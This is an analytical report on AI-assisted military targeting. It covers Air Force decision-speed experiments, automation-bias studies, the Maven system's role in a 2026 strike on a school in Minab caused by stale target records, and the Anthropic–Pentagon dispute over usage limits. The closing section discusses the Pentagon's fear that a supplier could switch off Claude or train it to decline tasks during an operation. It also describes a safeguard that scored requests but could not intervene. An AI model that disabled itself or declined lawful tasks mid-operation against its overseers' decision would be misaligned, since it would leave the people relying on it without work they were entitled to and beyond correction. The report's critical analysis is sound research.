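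## Experiments on how fast people and software decide

In the example of a division under drone attack, disconnecting the whole network made sense only if the checks took less than two minutes. Experiments could show whether officers can check that fast. The US Air Force has run several since 2025 on how quickly people and software make battle decisions. But its published times cover choosing what to do, not realising that the data are bad and stopping.

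### Four delays before a pause

Before a pause takes effect, someone has to notice a problem, understand it well enough to know what to stop, and reach a person with the authority to stop it, who then has to get the order carried out. These four steps can take very different amounts of time within one incident. In November 1979, American officers noticed anomalies within a minute but took almost six minutes to decide that the warning was false. The Iranian operator who fired at PS752 never reached anyone with authority.

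A wrongful attack can go ahead at any point in this sequence, so the total time matters most. The AI-assisted strikes on Iran hit an average of one target every three minutes. At that pace, a force that needs nine minutes to pause will attack about three more targets first.

Some of this delay used to pass while staff were still planning. If a staff takes 16 minutes to plan an attack, an officer with a doubt has that long to raise it before anyone can approve the plan. But the officer may still be working out which feed is bad when the plan is ready for approval if software produces it in eight seconds.

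### The DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Companies and a military software team write tools for one part of air battle managers' work, which is directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares results with and without the tools. Most of the published figures come from Air Force press releases, which don't include the number of participants.

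| | DASH-1, April 2025 | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions towards a target or other object are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapons to targets | Build a fuller plan, including routes, fuel and supporting forces |
| Participants | US and Canadian battle managers, five software teams | Air Force battle managers, seven software teams | US, Canadian and British personnel, seven software teams |
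| Time without software | Not published | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time with software | One-seventh of the time without it | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under one minute |
| Share usable | Software errors on par with human ones | On par with people; 70 per cent for one tool | 97 per cent for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers in DASH-1 first worked through a combat scenario unaided, then faced similar scenarios with new software tools. With the tools, they decided seven times faster on average, and the tools produced three times as many valid solutions. But the unaided round always came first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from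 that of the tools by giving half the crews the tools in the first round.

In DASH-2, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives ten seconds instead of eight, a minor difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave an early figure of only 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop. This much larger gap probably arose because Claude and Ohlund were counting different things.

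The reported number of options also varies. Ten plans against three is about a threefold increase, but the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports a thirtyfold increase. According to the same article, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can compare 300 options in the few minutes available for each problem, so extra options are of little use past a certain point.

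### Fast plans that would not work

Claude also said that some of the machine-generated plans were not viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he cites software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can stop the weapon from detecting its target. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

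This is compatible with the official statement that the software was as accurate as people, because people make many mistakes too. The Department of War says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of a tool's 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and the change would reduce that to fewer than 600. A crew that produces a few dozen plans with the same share of valid ones makes far fewer bad plans, and someone who knows how each plan was made can answer questions about it.

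The 400-fold figure leaves out the time needed to check the plans. If a person needs one minute to check each plan, the software's ten plans are ready after about ten minutes and the crew's three after 19. The software is then about six times faster per checked plan. The one-minute check is hypothetical, but DASH-1, which timed people using the tools, found a seven-fold gain.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives accuracy figures for DASH-3 of 97 per cent for the best tool and 48 per cent for people. Comparing the best of several tools with ordinary crews overstates the software's advantage. The experiment also did not fully simulate weather, and the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand, so the result is poor evidence that anyone had fixed the kind of error Claude described.

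Ohlund described other limits of the experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and about 20 pages of new material to read first. One airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified approximations instead of the networks and performance data that the crews knew. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered material that the best tools retained in full. That is an advantage in a crisis, but a crew working on its usual problems would presumably do better than 48 per cent.

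Ohlund said the developers of the best tool had also normalised all its data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies to software working from data that had just been cleaned. If an enemy altered a feed a minute ago, nobody will have cleaned that data, and a tool that retains everything will also retain the false entries. Major General Michele Edmondson, who oversees the Air Force's communications and cyber systems, told the conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service struggles with data integrity.

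Another general at that conference, Luke Cropsey, suggested restricting AI to narrow uses, where operators still have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. This would help them catch bad data, because people usually notice an error when a result surprises them. A battle manager who knows which weapons work in cloud will question a recommendation to use an infrared missile on an overcast day. DASH-3 put people in situations where they had the least basis for such a judgement, and a real multi-domain battle might do the same.

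### Joining the tools together

Producing a plan is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH joined the three functions from the earlier DASH events, so that one company's software passed its output to another's. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task but finished five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one officer's recollection after a week of practice, but it is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH-1. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

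Joining tools also lets their errors accumulate. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time, errors are independent and nobody checks between steps, three steps will all be right about 91 per cent of the time, and all 13 steps about 67 per cent. In MASH, the Air Force's own software connects the companies' tools so that the Air Force can swap one for another. Officers might use the same arrangement to drop a suspect tool and keep the rest.

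Ohlund also pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. Sochia's ten minutes or so per task therefore might not include the time needed to get an answer from anyone senior. A battle manager who wanted to stop such an operation might have to go through the same general.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, has tested the Maven Smart System in Scarlet Dragon, a series of targeting exercises that began in 2020 (MeriTalk, 2024). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, according to the study, 20 people were doing targeting work that had required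 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

CSET cites Emelia Probasco's 2024 study *Building the Tech Coalition* as the source of the comparison between 20 and 2,000 staff. The 20 worked in a targeting cell during the corps's exercises, while the 2,000 is a historical figure for a force fighting a war in 2003. Nobody gave the two groups the same targets and compared the results, so the claim that they did equivalent work is an estimate. The 2003 staff also had to deal with real intelligence gaps, real allies and enemy fire. The software surely saves much labour, but the 100-to-one ratio is not a measured effect.

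The 2024 study also describes the corps's goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Split evenly among 20 people, that would allow each person 72 seconds per decision.

A smaller staff could make a pause faster or slower, but the staffing comparison measures neither effect. Twenty people can probably reach their commander sooner than 2,000 can, but there are fewer of them to notice a problem. If each person independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of spotting a bad feed, the chance that at least one of them would spot it would be about 86 per cent with 2,000 people and 2 per cent with 20. The real difference must be smaller, because most of the 2,000 would never have looked at that feed.

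### Who defers to the software

People may follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, rejecting such advice even when it is good, is called algorithm aversion.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as belonging to their own side or an adversary. Some had no help, while others received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was, and measured whether people changed their answers after seeing the advice.

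People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the software's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their ability. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make an operator more likely to accept a false track. Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to trust their system, would fit this pattern.

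However, the researchers could assign the advice at random but not people's knowledge of AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways, such as education or confidence. The participants were members of the public who were in no danger and had no commander. The experiment did not time a pause. The closest it came to the problem of compromised data was to vary how competent the adviser was said to be, which did affect people's decisions. But telling someone that an adviser is less capable is different from telling them that an enemy may have altered the data a minute ago.

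### After repeated false alarms

No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have timed military operators after a warning that their data might be corrupted, or after repeated false alarms about it. Older research on ordinary alarms gives some idea of how they might respond.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an unreliable alarm helped them watch for system failures. False alarms hurt overall performance more than missed failures did. They made the students less willing to act when the alarm sounded and less willing to assume that all was well when it was silent. An enemy who provokes false alarms might therefore slow a crew by making its members hesitate over real alarms and spend more time checking good data.

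Professionals may cope better with false alerts. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts from actual air traffic control operations, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 per cent were false, yet the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones more often or responded to them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict developing on radar.

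That independent view probably explains much of the difference. Strategic Air Command officers had something similar in 1980 because they received direct sensor feeds. An operator who sees only a fused picture is more like the students and cannot easily tell a true alarm from a false one. The controllers' alarms also concerned aircraft on a radar picture they had good reason to trust, whereas an alarm about compromised data puts the picture itself in doubt.

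### Timing the decision to distrust the data

| Study | What it measured | Which of the four times it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DASH and MASH | Time to produce or choose plans, and how many were usable | None |
| 18th Airborne Corps comparison | Staff needed for targeting work | None |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Whether people changed an answer after advice | None, though it bears on noticing |
| Dixon, Wickens and McCarley | Responses to failures with an unreliable alarm | Mainly noticing |
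| Wickens and colleagues | Controllers' responses to real alerts | Understanding and acting, merged |

None of these studies measured how long it takes to reach someone with stop authority. The best evidence on that still comes from accident investigations, which cover few cases, most of which ended badly. An anecdote in The War Zone shows why a fast stop is not enough. In a test several years ago, a fighter pilot with stop authority switched off an AI assistant at once, before it could help him, because he was convinced that it would endanger him. Nothing in the article suggests that the software was faulty.

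A better experiment could build on DASH-2. Experienced crews would match weapons to targets using software they had already practised on. In a few problems, the organisers would secretly alter the data by slowing a radar clock, freezing a video feed or attaching an IFF reply to the wrong track. An alarm would sound in some of the altered problems and some of the unaltered ones. Half the crews would first spend a day with frequent false alarms. The person with authority to stop the system would be in another building, with other work to do and a radio link that sometimes failed.

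The organisers would record when a crew member first questioned the data, when somebody correctly identified the compromised feed, when the person with authority to pause the system answered, and when the last battery confirmed that it had stopped. They would also time the restart. Crews would lose points for attacking friendly or civilian aircraft and for letting real attackers through, because without the second penalty the best strategy would be to pause every time.

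Altered data would have to be rare, because crews who expect it often will be unusually watchful. If one problem in 20 is altered, it takes 2,400 problems to collect 120 altered ones. At the DASH-2 pace of about 20 problems an hour, that is 120 hours of crew time, or four hours for each of 30 crews. Each crew's first altered problem would be the most informative, because afterwards the crew would be looking for the next one.

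The Air Force already has some of the equipment needed to test how long false data could go unchallenged. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the service's research laboratory used software to measure each trial in the July 2026 DASH experiment as it ran. The rules of engagement changed during the scenarios, so the organisers can evidently alter a problem while a crew is working on it. An armed force may already have run such a test and kept the results secret, since they would help an enemy.

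## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

In the Air Force's experiments, the best tool used data that its developers had just cleaned. But when US Central Command (CENTCOM) attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, some of its target records were more than ten years old. That day, the first of the war, American missiles hit a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CENTCOM's staff had processed the site through the Maven Smart System, the software that American forces now use for much of their targeting.

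### What Maven shows and where people approve

The US government owns Maven, and the company Palantir develops it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps among its data. Officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day. AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, help staff search this material for possible targets.

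Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the next step in a March video. According to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the software identifies a possible target and moves it into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Staff previously did this in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections along by hand. That was slower, but each transfer probably gave somebody another look at the target.

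Analysts and imagery specialists still determine what the target is, targeting officers choose the weapon and timing, lawyers advise, a commander approves the attack, and a crew launches the weapon. Maven can shorten the work at most of these stages without removing anyone. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that work that once took hours now takes minutes.

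Maven recognised objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather. These figures are old, and they measure a different problem from the one in the Minab strike, in which staff could find the building without software but needed to know what people used it for.

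Many more people gained access to Maven during 2026. Since 1 October, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to use it. Previously only selected units could, and only on a secret network. About 5,500 Marines used it in one month that summer. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, a weak source, reports that the deputy defence secretary ordered all the services to adopt it by September. NATO bought its own version in 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations.

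Wider use also makes switching Maven off more disruptive. The Marines now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application, so an officer who stopped the whole system over a bad target record would stop those reports too.

### The strike and the dead

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. On 7 March President Donald Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had done it. ProPublica reports that a day later Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. Iran has no Tomahawks. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that American analysts had already finished the first two stages of a damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The United States has not publicly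 accepted responsibility, but there is little doubt that it fired the missiles.

The death toll is less certain. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 in total. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Free Press Journal gives more than 150, with at least 123 children. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave the most detailed breakdown, which Mehr News relayed in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child, also 156 in total. Mehr is an Iranian agency, so its report calls for caution. Still, Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and coffins, and the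 lower totals have more independent support than the figure of 182.

The Pentagon has published no findings on the strike. A general from outside CENTCOM investigated and submitted a first report in April, which CENTCOM has kept. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The causes were still not public on 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an article on the Russian regional site 72news.ru that relays The Atlantic.

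CENTCOM also never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, though anyone can check the site's physical history.

### An old record of a changed site

In 2013 the school and the base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) stood in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted structures, a football pitch and assembly areas. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that an image taken on 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, shows people in front of the school. The school also had a website,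 and Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of it.

American records still described the site as an IRGC facility. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that CENTCOM created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Reports differ on how old that information was. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN as reporting that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Both reports could be right if the record was older than the images. But images from 2019 should have shown the fence and the football pitch. The images may have been older or less detailed than reported,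 or perhaps nobody recognised what was in them.

One analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the main record, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. In his office's *Letter to SecDef on Minab strikes*, Senator Tim Kaine complained to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

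### The warnings that commanders could override

Stale data usually raise no alarm, but CNN's sources said there were warnings in this case. The Pentagon has an older target database, MIDB, and a newer one, MARS, meant to replace it. Both issued warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Xinhua report on CNN's findings. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

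These accounts do not make clear whether the warning was on the Minab record itself or on Iranian records generally. If nearly every record had a warning, the warning gave a commander no reason to single out Minab.

Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets as the war approached, so analysts first updated their information on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. This order was sensible because launchers move and can kill American soldiers within minutes. But CENTCOM attacked an old, unchecked building on the first day, although the same reasoning suggests leaving such buildings until last, after somebody has had time to look at them.

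A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had also treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take feasible precautions. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires, and no court has ruled on the strike.

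### Who could have stopped it

No public account names the people involved. The table combines what officials have told reporters with what someone in each post would normally know.

| Person | What that person knew or could have found out | Power to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Database analyst | One had seen by 2019 that the site had changed | Could record a doubt, but not where targeting staff would see it |
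| Targeting officer | The age of the record, the warning and newer satellite images | Could leave the site off the list or send it back for checking |
| Lawyer | The contents of the target file, and its date if somebody asked | Could advise the commander against the attack |
| Approving commander | The warning, and how little time the staff had had | Could refuse, postpone or cancel |
| Weapon crew | Coordinates and a launch order, probably little else | Could hold the launch if ordered, or if something looked wrong |

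The analyst had the least power to act, despite having the best information. Suspending the record in 2019 would have delayed nothing, because no war was under way. If any analyst could suspend a record until someone resolved the doubt, targeting staff would have seen the suspension seven years later, even if the analyst had moved on. Doubts would have to be recorded in one shared system, because a suspension in an unconnected tool would have been as useless as the note.

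The targeting officer could have caught the error without suspecting anything about the school, by routinely checking a recent image before using an old record. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had checked this target with Israeli forces before the strike.

It is not public whether a lawyer reviewed the site. A lawyer who saw a file describing a naval facility would have had little reason to object, since such a facility is a lawful target. Asking how old the information was would have been more useful, and the duty to verify would have justified it.

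A specialist in protecting civilians might also have asked about the site, but none reviewed it. CENTCOM once had ten people in such jobs, and cuts under Hegseth had left one. A review was not required, so the full team might not have reviewed the site either.

Of the five, the commander could most easily have stopped the strike, and the weapon crew had the least reason to. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so one launched from 500 kilometres away takes about 34 minutes to arrive. Recent versions can accept a new target in flight, so somebody may have had about half an hour to divert the missiles. But anyone checking the coordinates against the order would have found that they matched.

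### Maven's part in the error

People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven processed the site under its old label and listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. There is no public evidence that the software malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was a common kind of human error.

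According to later reports citing officials familiar with the inquiry, some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are true, some staff believed the software was performing a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. That belief could plausibly lead a person in the loop to check very little. But the inquiry remains unpublished, and nobody outside it can tell how many people held this belief or whether it affected the decision.

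Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly found some anomalies already. The function can compare only the data it receives, so it could not have found the 2019 note without a connection to the tool that held it. It might have found the school by comparing the coordinates with a public map. Some targeting experts favour making that check automatic, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The danger is that staff who once trusted Maven to make a check it did not make will now have a good reason to trust it, and will check the intelligence themselves even less often.

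### Giving target records an expiry date

The power to pause a system is of little use when nobody suspects a problem. If CENTCOM had stopped all attacks for half an hour on 28 February without giving anyone a task, the pause would almost certainly have revealed nothing.

Spot checks work better because they can find errors before anyone suspects the data. One person who spends ten minutes on each record can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If 5 per cent of a list of 1,000 records are badly out of date, a random sample of 48 has about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of them, which would give the commander a reason to check the rest. But the same sample has less than a 5 per cent chance of including the record for one particular school.

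An expiry date does not depend on anyone suspecting an error in a record or finding it by chance. After a set time, the software would refuse to put the record on a strike list until somebody had attached newer evidence. The pause rule can be used to set that time. Suppose that one in 100 military buildings passes to civilian use each year. With W at 90 and D at 10, the threshold is 10 per cent, as before, and a record would need checking after about ten and a half years. But a building usually loses little value as a target during a short delay. If D is only 1 and W stays at 90, the threshold drops to about 1.1 per cent and the record should expire after about 13 months.

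The rate of change is invented, and many buildings that lose their military use stand empty instead of becoming schools. Even so, it is hard to find plausible numbers that would justify attacking a building based on a ten-year-old record without checking the building again.

The work would be manageable. Checking 20,000 sites once a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two people working full time. At an hour per site, it would take about 12 people. The agency that maintains the database might reasonably answer that good analysts are scarce, and that checking warehouses would leave them less time for missile launchers.

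Expiry dates could also fail in the same way as the existing reviews. If an officer can renew a record by confirming that it is still labelled "IRGC facility", the new date only makes old information look current. Renewal should require a recent image and a separate check of each building. There was a naval base in Minab, so a reviewer who asked only whether the base was still there would have renewed a record that also covered a school.

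Commanders would want an override, and they should have one, because a country that suffers a surprise attack might otherwise find much of its target list expired when it most needs it. The override should cover only targets that threaten somebody at that moment, since most of those are mobile and will have fresh detections anyway. It should not be available for "expediency". On 28 February the United States chose when to begin, and could have left the expired buildings for later.

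### One target every 86 seconds

General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM until 2025, said that the command had built a system for attacking "over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with the capacity to do even more". He added that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the same system against Iran. People involved in the Minab inquiry say that American forces attacked more than a thousand targets on the first day. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a force working at this pace will attack about one wrong target a day.

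Rechecking each target for ten minutes would take 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, of work a day. Seven reviewers on duty around the clock could just manage it, but they would be busy 99 per cent of the time, so a few difficult cases would start a queue. Nine reviewers would be busy about 77 per cent of the time, but keeping nine on duty takes 27 people on eight-hour shifts, more than the 20 who did the targeting work in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises. A force that counts the staff it saves with software should subtract the staff it needs to check the results.

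These checks need not delay the attacks, because reviewers can work on targets scheduled for later. For planned targets, they can start before the war. Five people could check 1,000 records in a little over four working days. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as choosing targets in an emergency, especially in an operation that a country starts by choice. However, staff added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and these would also have needed checking.

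Pausing everything for 30 minutes creates a backlog of about 21 targets. If the force then resumes at exactly 1,000 targets a day, every later attack comes half an hour late. If it can attack 1,200 a day, it clears the backlog in two and a half hours.

Which targets are waiting matters more. In half an hour, a missile launcher may fire or drive 27 kilometres at 15 metres per second, aircraft may take off, and commanders may leave a meeting. A runway, a fuel depot or a warehouse will still be there. A naval base's buildings will also remain, but its crews and boats can leave once other strikes have warned them. That is a reason to attack a base early, but it does not apply to every building inside the old boundary. CENTCOM could have struck the boats and the quay while somebody checked the rest.

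For a single building the pause rule gives a very low threshold. Suppose that ten minutes' delay costs a tenth of a life on average, that a wrongful attack kills 150 people, and that a check exposes the error nine times in ten. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 150) ≈ 0.0007,

or about one in 1,350. For a launcher about to fire at a barracks, D might be 20 lives. The threshold would then be about 13 per cent, and a commander with a fresh detection should usually attack.

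### Somalia and the claim that AI reduces harm

Civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced Maven there, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Namir Shabibi did the analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties, to test the claim by supporters of AI targeting that it makes attacks more accurate as well as faster. Shabibi reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed, and that its developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

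*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) cannot show that Maven caused the rise. The military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so nobody outside can compare strikes with and without it. Other things also changed around the same time. In March 2017, Trump loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia, and the number of American strikes there climbed steeply over the next two years. More strikes would probably kill more civilians even if the software made each one slightly safer. The paper's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence of reduced harm, is much easier to defend. The Pentagon could test the claim properly by publishing civilian deaths per strike for similar attacks with and without Maven.

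Shabibi also describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

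If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was about who was in it. That kind of error is harder to prevent than the one in Minab, because an expiry date would not exclude a detection only a few seconds old, and a commander with soldiers on the ground has a strong reason not to wait.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon expects software to take on more of these decisions. In April 2026, less than two months after the Minab strike, it approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, reports that it describes current practice as keeping a human in the loop, where a person initiates actions. The document also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

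This would put the human on the loop. The passage is in a chapter about the future of targeting, so it predicts this change but does not order any unit to make it. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years, and it is unclear whether any of the revision came from the war with Iran.

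When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Another official told Lyngaas that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", although the directive does not require one. The statement to Bloomberg is compatible with the doctrine, which is about the future, because the official was describing the present. But the statement promises a human only for "critical" decisions. If renewing a target record or putting a building on a list does not count as critical, software could do both, and the Pentagon could still truthfully say that a person had approved the attack.

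According to the doctrine, AI could corroborate target information by comparing data from several platforms. This would be an improvement if each platform had collected its own data on the site, but not if they had all copied the same old database entry.

A person monitoring 1,000 attacks a day would have 86 seconds for each, if they came one at a time. That might be enough to notice a vehicle turning into a crowded street, but not to discover that a building labelled as a naval facility had become a school ten years earlier, unless the software displayed the record's date and a recent picture beside the label.

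## The supplier's power to stop: Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the day before American missiles hit the school in Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, one of the AI tools that help military staff search for targets. He accused its maker, Anthropic, of trying to dictate how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a risk to national security. But the Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, so American forces were still using it when they went to war.

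### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the known facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

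That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

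The immediate practical difference may have been small. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. But Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that attack without further approval, so Anthropic's restriction could have mattered later.

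Anthropic refused, and Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on social media. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. On 4 March the Pentagon told Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk under two laws.

### Refusing, training and switching off

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He conflated three powers that a supplier can have over its software.

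| Power | When it takes effect | What Anthropic had on military systems | What the Pentagon feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a use by contract | Before use, if the customer keeps its promise | Two restrictions that it could not enforce technically | A company with an approval role in operations |
| Training a model to decline tasks | Whenever a user asks for such a task | Control over how it trained each model, but not over whether the Pentagon installed it | A future model that failed at a critical moment |
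| Switching off or altering a model in use | At any moment the supplier chooses | None, according to its sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut | Sabotage during an operation |

Anthropic could not see the military's requests to Claude, so the Pentagon could have broken the contract without the company noticing. A safeguard in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the safeguard could not intervene.

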